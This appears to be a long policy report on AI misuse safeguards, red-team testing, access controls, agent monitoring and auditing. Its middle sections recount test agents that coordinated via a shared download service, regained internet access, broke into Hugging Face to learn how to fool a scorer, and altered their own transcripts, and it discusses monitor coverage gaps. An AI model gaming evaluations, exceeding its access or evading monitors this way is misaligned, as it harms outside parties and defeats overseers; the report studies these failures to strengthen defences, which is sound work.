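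The testers, known as a red team, receive a list of harmful requests that specialists consider representative of what an attacker would need. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). The testers should be more skilled than the attackers they stand in for and know at least as much about the system. The developer should pay them large sums for getting past the safeguards, and they shouldn't own shares in the company. Apart from the routine fixes it would make after release, the developer shouldn't train the safeguards on the testers' prompts, because the test would then measure how well the safeguards recognise those testers' particular tricks.

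### Turning effort into risk

The test produces a curve for each tester, relating the time spent evading safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled. Clymer and colleagues use these curves to estimate how many attackers would give up. Suppose a novice with an unprotected model gets through Q useful requests a day, so that r requests take r/Q days. If evading the safeguards for those r requests takes an extra E(r) days, the novice reaches the same chance of success later:

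p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

The expected harm per year is then

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a success, p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend. The developer calculates this for a world with the protected assistant and a world with no assistant. The difference is the risk that the release adds.

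As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 100 people a year attempt an attack that needs 60 requests. With an unprotected model they can make two requests a day, so the attack takes 30 days, and 40 people persist that long. If each of them has a 2% chance of success, an average of 0.8 attacks succeed per year. Suppose the red team finds that evading the safeguards adds 90 days. Only five people persist for 120 days, so the average falls to 0.1. If 0.05 attacks per year would have succeeded without any AI, releasing the safeguarded model adds 0.05 per year, compared with 0.75 for the unprotected model.

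The safeguards in this example work by making evasion so laborious that people give up. If someone publishes a method that makes evasion nearly instant, E(r) drops to about zero and the risk returns to 0.8. Attackers can copy the fastest method, even if the average tester needed 90 days.

Clymer and colleagues say that some of the model's assumptions are false, but think developers can allow for this by choosing cautious values. One assumption is that the release doesn't lead more people to try. If it doubled the number of attempts in the invented example, the added risk would triple from 0.05 to 0.15.

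The red team keeps working after release, using anything that appears on social media or the black market. When the estimated risk approaches the limit, the imaginary developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues checked whether a month was enough by simulating a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the limit, because novices need a long time to complete an attack.

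That result depends on the attack being slow. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month is too long if a user can do great harm within days, and they leave such threats to future work. Many cyberattacks are that fast, so their method suits biology better. Even for biology, they call the calculation a toy model with very uncertain inputs. Its output is too imprecise to quote to two decimal places, but the calculation requires a developer to state how many attackers it expects, how patient they are and how long the safeguards would delay them.

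### When testers get through

Skilled testers usually get past safeguards. AISI's testers defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse, and Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model that resists every attack. Developers therefore have to judge how serious each bypass is, and in June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious one was.

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted defenders. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks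 a wide range of forbidden abilities.

Three days after the release, the government imposed export controls on both models, having learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, with the bypass, Fable 5 identified some software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave other models the same work, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. On that evidence, the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Amazon and the government could check it by running the same models.

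Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic reports, found both extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Bove (2026) called this a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

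The 99% figure applies to a technique that Anthropic already knew about when it trained the classifier. A useful retest also needs to include new attacks, written by people who know about the repair. It needs to include ordinary tasks too, because the new classifier blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than the old one did. Anthropic acknowledges this increase but gives no figure for it, so customers can't tell how much the repair disrupts their work.

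Anthropic objected that if every narrow bypass led to a recall, no frontier model could stay on the market. That is probably right, since Anthropic says every safeguard in the industry can be bypassed in narrow ways. But three days after release, the government could hardly have known how narrow this bypass was. A short suspension to check seems defensible for a model with these abilities. The suspension lasted more than two weeks, partly because nobody had agreed in advance what would count as a serious bypass.

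Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little skill and retrying it takes to use
- how easily someone could get hold of it

Amazon's finding would score very low on the first of these, while a universal jailbreak that anyone could copy from a website would score high on most of them. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Governments may reasonably want their own people to do the scoring.

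### What companies have committed to

Few developers have promised anything this thorough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On deployment measures, which are safeguards against misuse, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind shared the top score of 40%. The other nine companies scored between 10% and 30%.

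No company had committed to a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a success rate below 1% for attempts to get round them, or shown that its planned safeguards would be enough for the dangers it described. Stelling and colleagues found outside verification of these measures "almost fully absent". OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored highest, at 25%, for describing an optional external check, while Anthropic scored 10%.

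These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more than it has promised. Six months after scoring 10% on outside verification, Anthropic had several outside teams attacking Fable 5. But a company can drop a voluntary practice without breaking a commitment, and it will be most tempted to do so when a rival is about to release something better.

### Deciding who gets in

If a developer doesn't trust its safeguards, it can restrict who uses the model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders instead of releasing it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

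The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic wanted the partners to fix such flaws before attackers had a similar model. In the meantime, the company planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Claude Opus model, so that any early failures would do less harm.

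By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. A week before it released Fable 5, it also wrote that general release would require safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

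The two announcements are hard to reconcile, but Anthropic had said that the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise, and for Fable 5 it seems to have put strength first. It set the classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless, with a wider safety margin than in any earlier launch. Defenders who needed to make such requests had to apply for special access.

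Since October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered that access in three tiers. Each includes recent Claude Mythos models:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised simulated attacks, developing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
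| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

An individual applying for Defense Access must show a passport or similar document and describe their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. These checks establish who someone is but give little evidence of what they intend. They still help, because an attacker who has shown a passport risks arrest, and one who loses an account will struggle to open another. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, the checks increase E(r).

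Identity checks don't help if an attacker takes over the account of someone who has already passed them. Anthropic therefore requires organisations to use multi-factor authentication and to replace their access keys at least every seven days, and it is tightening both rules on 15 December. For the higher tiers, it also requires background checks on staff. It keeps customers' data, with some exceptions, to look for misuse. Even so, two days is too short to investigate anyone very deeply, and Defense Access relies heavily on the classifiers that remain on.

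### Models that anyone can download

Every protection described so far requires the developer to run the model on its own servers. Someone who downloads a model's weights can leave out the filters and train away the refusals, and has no account for the developer to suspend. Bowen and colleagues therefore call it clearly unsafe to publish a model's weights if the model shows dangerous abilities without safeguards. They add that attackers can use open-weight models to develop techniques that may also work on closed ones.

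Open-weight models are close behind closed ones. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model trailed the best public closed models by about three months. The research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). The cybersecurity figure matters more here because general benchmarks cover many harmless skills.

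Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so a lag of six to seven months would have ended in October or November. This is a rough guide because the lag is an estimate for the whole field and Mythos Preview was unusually strong. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards. On either estimate, restricting a closed model can delay attackers' access to an ability but can't prevent it.

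Open-weight models may also weaken the protections on closed ones. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic had both kept the option of judging their safeguards by comparison with what competitors do. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its requirements if another developer reached a dangerous level without equivalent protections, because Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. If every company did this, the least careful developer would set the standard for the rest.

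### Is the delay worth its cost?

A delay is useful if defenders can act during it, as they can in cybersecurity. Once a software maker fixes a flaw and its customers install the fix, no attacker can use the flaw, even one who gets a powerful open-weight model six months later.

Anthropic says the bottleneck is now verifying, reporting and patching flaws rather than finding them. CyberScoop cites a joint report by the security organisations Cloud Security Alliance, SANS Institute and OWASP, which warned that organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to exploit flaws faster than anyone can patch them. CyberScoop also reports that users of Claude Security, a product built on one of Anthropic's public models, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. At that rate, patching the 10,000 flaws that Glasswing's partners had found by June would take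 about 14 weeks, well within the open-weight lag. The real backlog will take longer, since people tend to fix the easy flaws first and many users are slow to install updates.

The delay mostly harms defenders without access. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 organisations had Mythos Preview, roughly one in a thousand at best. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and that OpenAI was already vetting applicants in a similar way. An Anthropic manager told Axios that Fable 5's cautious settings would block some legitimate security work.

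The rules also favour established firms. A small testing company with no recognised accreditation can get Red Team Access only if it registered at least a year ago, employs at least two certified testers and can document recent work for a client. Anthropic warns that approved users will still find some permitted work blocked.

Restricting Mythos Preview in April was a good decision. The model was well ahead of its rivals, it had found flaws in software that nearly everyone uses, and a few dozen organisations could fix many of them for everyone. By December the case for limiting a model of that strength to so few organisations was much weaker. Attackers are getting closer to having an equivalent model, and a regional hospital or volunteer maintainer without access must defend against them with worse tools. Access should therefore widen at least as fast as open-weight models catch up.

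Anthropic has roughly followed that course, expanding Glasswing in June and opening Defense Access to individuals in October. According to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026), in August the company also widened access to Mythos 5's security abilities and offered $35 million in usage credits to help open-source developers fix flaws.

The same timetable would be reckless for help with pathogens. Nobody can protect a population from a virus in 14 weeks, and instructions for making a virus help an attacker much more than they help people developing a vaccine. AI developers restrict this help mainly to limit how many people could try to make one, and that reason still applies after defenders have had a few months to prepare.

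## Where deployment begins and what monitoring must cover

Refusals, filters and identity checks limit what the public can do with a released model. A developer's own staff use the model before release, and sometimes switch those protections off to measure what it can do. OpenAI was running such tests in July 2026 when its models attacked another company.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The tests used a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could exploit software flaws, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Each agent worked in a sandbox without direct internet access but could download software packages through an internal service. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, all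 meant to work alone.

About 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave one another messages through the shared service. By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents took part in the attack. Many were stuck, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents soon worked out how to produce answers without solving the tasks, but wrongly believed that the scoring software would check how they had done it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

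The agents regained internet access on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI states in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied a small amount of private data into a public dataset and later took control of a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data or products.

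Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI didn't know for about a week that its own agents were responsible. It realized this on 20 July and said so publicly a day later. CyberScoop reports that 15 state attorneys general then wrote to demand more details, and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena.

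A perfect release decision would not have prevented any of this, because the model that did most of the damage was never a candidate for release. Like OpenAI, Anthropic was surprised. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that a Mythos model in internal use at Anthropic gained unauthorised access. The company found out when the model emailed one of its researchers, who was having lunch in a park.

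Deployment can sensibly be said to begin when a developer connects a model to tools that could affect anything outside the task. Reserving the word for products would make the July incident a laboratory accident that better containment would fix, even though the agents had tools, worked for days and could reach systems that other people relied on. An outsider whose servers are under attack faces the same problem whether the agent belongs to a customer or a researcher. Legal requirements begin much later. Booth found no law on the security of internal deployments, and reports that California and New York require companies to disclose an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

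### Would the usual guardrails have caught it?

OpenAI states that its product guardrails would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe. Its filters would have flagged the agents' answers, and its auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky actions before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. In a later test, the standard product instructions and harness reduced the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also has a monitor that reads models' written reasoning, and says the version in use by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

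These claims are plausible, but OpenAI made them with hindsight. It had used its investigation to make the monitor better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so a good result on the same incident gives limited evidence about the next one. Wijk and colleagues did not check the claims, which were outside the scope of their work. A hundredfold reduction also offers less protection when agents share what they find. Applied evenly to the 700 attackers, it would leave seven, and in July hundreds of agents copied what a single agent had discovered.

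If OpenAI is right, though, it already had much of what it needed but had not connected it to these tests. The filters had to be off, but a monitor that only reads what an agent does and alerts a person doesn't affect the score unless the model notices it and behaves differently. Developers can therefore turn off refusals for a capability test and keep the monitoring on.

### What to record about internal use

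An evaluation of a model's internal use should describe the arrangement precisely enough for someone else to spot its weak points. The July incident suggests what that description needs to include:

| Subject | What to record | What happened in July or before |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Every system an agent can read, change or run code on, and any credentials it shares | Many test runs had used the same credentials for the download service |
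| Network access | Indirect routes to the internet as well as direct ones | The sandbox had no direct access, but the download service could reach the internet |
| Safeguards switched off | Which ones, for what reason, and what replaces them | Filters, product instructions and auto-review were off, and the reasoning monitor did not cover these tests |
| Time and effort | How long agents may work, and what they should do if a task proves impossible | Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board |
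| Authority to stop | Who can halt a run, and who must approve a restart | On-call staff saw suspicious activity in June and advised that the run could continue |

Because the sandbox had a download service, a record listing only "no internet access" would have been badly misleading about the risk, even though it described the sandbox accurately. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, therefore want assessors to examine both the restrictions on internal agents and whether the agents can get around them. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former auditor of nuclear plant systems, told Booth that nuclear plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet, a standard the sandbox did not meet.

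The record should also include the instructions given to the agents. Forlini notes that OpenAI has not published the prompt it used, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much the wording encouraged the agents to persist.

### Coverage and detection

Most monitoring systems for agents use another AI model to read the agent's actions, and often its reasoning, and flag anything suspicious for a person. Charnock and colleagues propose checking whether the monitors cover the activity that matters, whether they reliably flag harm, and what people then do with the flags.

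Coverage is the share of activity that is monitored. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports outside estimates that 75% to 94% of agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring, compared with 99.2% for the company's internal coding agents. An overall figure can hide important gaps because unmonitored activity is rarely spread at random. The July tests ran on a separate system where the reasoning monitor was not running, so the high coverage of coding agents did not extend to them. A developer should report coverage separately for each kind of work, starting with the agents that have the widest permissions.

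The detection rate is the share of harmful sessions that the monitor flags, counting only sessions it checks. A developer can't calculate it from ordinary traffic, since nobody knows how many harmful sessions the monitor missed. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current traffic, and red-team attacks. Using more test cases makes the estimate more precise. A monitor that catches 9 out of 10 planted incidents has a measured rate of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to almost 100%. With 90 out of 100, it runs from about 82% to 95%.

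The two measures multiply, so a monitor that covers 94% of harmful sessions and flags 90% of those catches about 85% of the total. Even that figure assumes an agent or attacker doesn't know where the gaps are.

### Rare harm and false alarms

A monitor also flags harmless sessions, and when harm is rare, these can far outnumber the harmful ones it catches. Suppose a service handles 10 million sessions, of which 10 are harmful, and its monitor flags 90% of harmful sessions and 0.1% of harmless ones. It would flag about 10,000 harmless sessions along with 9 harmful ones.

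true flags = 10 × 0.9 = 9

false flags = 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Only about one flag in 1,100 is a real case. At five minutes per flag, a person would need about 834 hours, or more than 100 working days, to review them all. Reviewers who see a thousand innocent sessions for every harmful one are also likely to start approving flagged sessions by habit.

A second stage could be a more expensive model that reads each flagged session in full. If it keeps 90% of the true flags and only 1% of the false ones, people then see about 108 sessions, of which 8 are harmful. But overall detection falls from 90% to 81%, because each stage can discard a real case.

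The developer can win most of that back by loosening the first stage. If the first monitor flags 99% of harmful sessions and 1% of harmless ones, it produces about 100,000 flags, far too many for people but manageable for a second model:

| Arrangement | Harmful sessions reaching a person | Harmless sessions reaching a person | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 9 | about 10,000 | 834 hours |
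| With a second stage | 8.1 | about 100 | 9 hours |
| Looser first stage, same second stage | 8.9 | about 1,000 | 84 hours |

The last arrangement detects almost as much harm as the first with a tenth of the human work. OpenAI's own system is structured similarly. It starts with probes, which are low-compute detectors that read a model's internal activity, followed by a model that reviews sessions, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally a human response.

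Real second stages will perform worse than this one. The harmless sessions that the first stage flags are the ones that look most like attacks, such as a security engineer testing their own network, so the second stage may well flag them too. If it flagged 10% of them instead of 1%, people in the second arrangement would have 1,000 false flags to review instead of 100. A disguise that gets a harmful session past one model may also get it past another, especially if both come from the same developer.

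A high base rate of attacks can also make a monitor's flags more reliable. Wijk and colleagues put the number of agents in the July tests in the tens of thousands. If there were 50,000, including 700 attackers, the original one-stage monitor would have produced 630 true flags and about 49 false ones, so 93% of its flags would have been correct. A false-alarm rate that makes a monitor nearly useless on public traffic may be low enough for a dangerous test, which is another reason to monitor such tests closely. A developer that reports a monitor's accuracy should therefore also report the traffic it was measured on and the number of flags per reviewer.

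### From a flag to a stopped run

Detecting misbehavior is of little use if nobody acts on it. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, links to an OpenAI case in which the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. An evaluator who recorded only the time to detection would have called this a fast response. It is better to record four intervals: from the act to the flag, from the flag to the start of human review, from the start of review to a decision, and from the decision to a stopped run. The slowest cases matter more than the average because a single long delay can give an agent enough time to do harm.

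In the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's problem was mostly how it responded to what it detected. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over the download service. They took it offline, removed the agents' access and fixed the weaknesses they knew about. The leaders handling that response did not understand the significance of the message board colleagues had seen in May. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a day later.

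All three warnings were genuine. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others, and OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. A better detector alone would not have fixed this, so an evaluation of monitoring should include a drill in which someone plants a realistic incident and checks whether the person with authority to stop the run hears about it and about what other teams already know.

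### What OpenAI changed

In August, OpenAI set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity, and the most severe alerts now page someone at any hour. If the responders can't establish within another 30 minutes that such an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. It is also setting clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The pause rule reverses the default of 27 June, when the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. The rule can work only if severe alerts are rare, which is why the stages of automated review matter.

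The company also widened its monitoring coverage. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools. For Astra-class models, the requirement extends to every use with tools. The monitor had also needed improvement. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) found several weaknesses in the system as it stood on 21 July.

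Containment changed as well. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments for training and testing. The company had its strongest models attack these environments, and they still found ways around some of the barriers, including new paths to the internet. The exercise was therefore worth doing, and the barriers are not enough on their own. In November, OpenAI described a system that can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. It also stops a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

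The 35 seconds begin when someone gives the order. Under the August targets, an agent could run for about an hour between the first alert and that order. An hour would have been enough in July, when the agents took about three days to get from the internet into Hugging Face's servers. It may not be enough for a faster model. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person.

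### What monitoring adds to testing

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests for known risks, and monitoring to understand how models behave in training and use. Nobody had written a test for whether hundreds of isolated agents would organise themselves to fool a scorer. The ExploitGym scores would not have revealed this behaviour either, because they show only whether an agent succeeded, not what it did to other people's servers along the way.

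Monitoring also covers far more behaviour than any test, as the model uses real tools on real tasks. This helps with evaluation awareness, because a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test will eventually misbehave in ordinary work, where monitoring can catch it. Monitoring helps less if the model also learns to recognise the monitor or stops writing down the reasoning that the monitor reads.

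Monitoring requires reliable records. In July, agents researched ways to alter the transcripts of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Rein argues that developers should treat anything an agent writes as untrusted, and protect the systems that record and display it as strictly as any other critical security system. Evaluators can check whether an agent has permission to change any record the monitor depends on.

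Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, thinks securing test environments is a "losing battle" if that is all developers do. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* quotes her reasoning that agents will be much more capable in six months, and that agents with the same motives will look hard for holes. Monitoring alone has the same limit. It gives developers time and evidence while they work on the motives, and the July transcripts provided plenty of evidence. But monitoring doesn't make a badly behaved model safe to run indefinitely.

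### What monitoring can't undo

Once OpenAI had identified its agents, it could shut them down, delete the accounts they had created and lock away the research model's weights, but the agents had already read Hugging Face's data, and that could not be undone. When harm is irreversible, a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards mostly helps with the investigation.

Blocking monitors, such as auto-review, hold an action until they have checked it, so they can prevent harm. But they pay more for each mistake. Suppose a blocking monitor wrongly stops one harmless action in 1,000, and an agent takes 1,000 actions in a long session. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful stop is

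1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

If a monitor stalls users' work in most sessions, they will look for a way to turn it off, so developers tend to block only actions that are hard to reverse. OpenAI's auto-review checks only actions that need elevated permissions. This is a reasonable compromise if the list of those actions is right, but the list could miss a tool like the download service in July, which was routine and which nobody thought of as a way out.

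### The cost to privacy

Monitoring a public service means reading what people type into it, including medical worries, legal problems and trade secrets. In the 10-million-session example, staff would read about 10,000 innocent people's sessions to find nine harmful ones. The second stage cuts that to about 100, which protects privacy and saves reviewers' time. But software still reads all 10 million, and the developer has to keep at least some of them long enough to investigate. Stored conversations can leak, and a court or government can demand them.

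The case for reading every session is much stronger inside the company than outside it. Internal agents mostly work on the developer's own code and systems, they often have wide permissions, and employees can be told that their sessions are monitored. Few people lose much privacy if a developer records every action of an agent in a cyber test. For the public, a developer should monitor more intrusively only where the danger is greater, with automated checks on ordinary chat, longer data retention for accounts that can use the most dangerous abilities, and human reading only after more than one stage of review has found reason for it. The developer should publish how many sessions its staff read and how many of those turned out to be harmful, because customers can't otherwise judge how much protection they get in return for their privacy.

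## What an outside auditor needs to see

If a developer claims that "our monitors cover all internal agents", the claim may well be true, but outsiders can check it only if the developer lets them see enough. The access that most outside testers have had is nearly useless for checking such a claim.

### One claim and four kinds of access

A reader with only the company's public documents can look for definitions of the claim's terms. "All" might exclude research models that the company never plans to release. "Cover" might mean that a monitor reads each agent's reasoning, or only that a log exists. The reader can also notice when an incident contradicts the claim. The attack on Hugging Face would have contradicted any such claim by OpenAI, because the agents came from tests that the reasoning monitor did not cover. Until an incident becomes public, the reader can only decide whether to believe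 the company.

Most third-party evaluations have given testers access to a model through an API, the interface other software uses to send it requests. With this access, they can test whether the model behaves differently when told about a monitor. But they can't find out whether a monitor is running on an internal research cluster, because their requests take a different route from those of the developer's own agents. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses monitor coverage as an example of a risk that depends as much on a company's procedures as on its model.

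With access to the logs, an auditor could draw 300 agent sessions at random and check that a monitor read each one. If all 300 pass, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the logged sessions went unmonitored. But even a very large sample can't include agents on systems that nobody connected to the logs, and those are the agents the auditor most wants to find. Access to the model's internals helps the auditor investigate whether the model recognises the monitor or reasons in ways the monitor can't read.

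To test the word "all", an auditor needs a list of agents that did not come from the monitoring team. On the developer's premises there are several places to get one, such as the records of which jobs used the company's chips and the register of credentials that agents hold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chip records contain 200 agent systems, the credentials register contains 150, and 120 appear in both. The chip records then include 80% of the systems in the register. If the two lists are independent, they probably include about 80% of all systems:

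total ≈ 200 / 0.8 = 250

The lists contain 230 different systems between them, so about 20 are probably missing from both. More may be missing, because a team that keeps a system off one list often keeps it off the other.

The auditor can also start a harmless agent in each environment, have it do something suspicious, and see whether an alert arrives. Engineers may know of exceptions that aren't in any register, such as a monitor switched off for an urgent experiment. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says of employees that "they help you find your blind spots."

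The auditor could then report how many unmonitored agents, if any, a search found using certain methods on certain dates. A company could probably still hide a cluster on purpose, but the gap in July looks like an oversight, and this kind of search is good at finding those.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know how hard the auditors looked. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose:

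| Level | What auditors examine | What they take on trust | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Much of the information the company supplies | The best practice as of January 2026, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Company-level risks too, with more non-public information | Less of what the company states | The proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
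| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Fewer assumptions than at AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same range, closely enough to rule out significant deception | No longer the company's honesty | Not yet feasible |

For the claim about monitors, an AAL-1 auditor might check the developer's own list of monitored agents. An AAL-2 auditor would look for agents missing from that list. An AAL-4 audit would probably require a full account of what all the company's chips were doing, which nobody can yet produce without exposing nearly everything the company does. Auditors today therefore have to assume that the company isn't lying in an organised way. A hospital choosing a supplier can probably accept that assumption, but rival governments checking a treaty could not.

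Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation because risk comes from how digital systems, computing hardware and management work together. They call judging the whole by one component an "abstraction error". For example, an auditor would not have learned from a careful evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's test environment had shared credentials, or that on-call staff let a suspicious run continue. An organisation-level audit would also cover the theft of models and user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

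Some reviews already work partly this way. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company had a release planned.

### Findings that expire

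A finding about monitoring can quickly become false if a team sets up a new test environment and forgets to connect the monitor. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. A finding on the sample claim might hold only while agents run in the eleven environments the auditor searched. If the developer added a twelfth, the finding would lapse until someone checked the new environment.

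Auditors would match the frequency of their checks to how fast things change. They would periodically examine governance and safety culture in depth, review the system again after a new release or serious incident, and use automated checks for things that change daily, such as software settings. This makes an audit more expensive and its conclusions harder to advertise, since a company can't keep promoting last year's certificate. But a customer who relies on an outdated report may be worse off than one with no report, because the customer with the report has stopped asking questions.

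### How embedded assessments could work

Automated checks and surprise gaps both favour auditors who stay on the premises over auditors who visit. Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a developer and its assessors have to settle before an embedded assessment:

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do assessors examine? | Agent monitoring, agents' permissions and security controls, model alignment, or other areas | All three named areas at a minimum |
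| How do they gather information? | Infrastructure, staff, documents | All of these, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they look? | When the developer chooses, at intervals, after events, or unannounced | All the time, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
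| On what terms? | Access rights, information security, independence, legal protection | All agreed in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, or a government body | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and in time a government |

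If the developer refuses a request for information, it has to give the assessors its reasons, so they can report what they did not see and why. The developer also has to publish a reply that lists which recommendations it will adopt and how, which makes the recommendations harder to ignore.

Unannounced inspections are listed as an option but not as a main recommendation. They would be especially useful for checking a claim about monitoring, since a developer that knows the inspection date can connect every monitor the night before. Assessors who are continuously present can achieve much the same thing if they are free to look wherever they like on any day.

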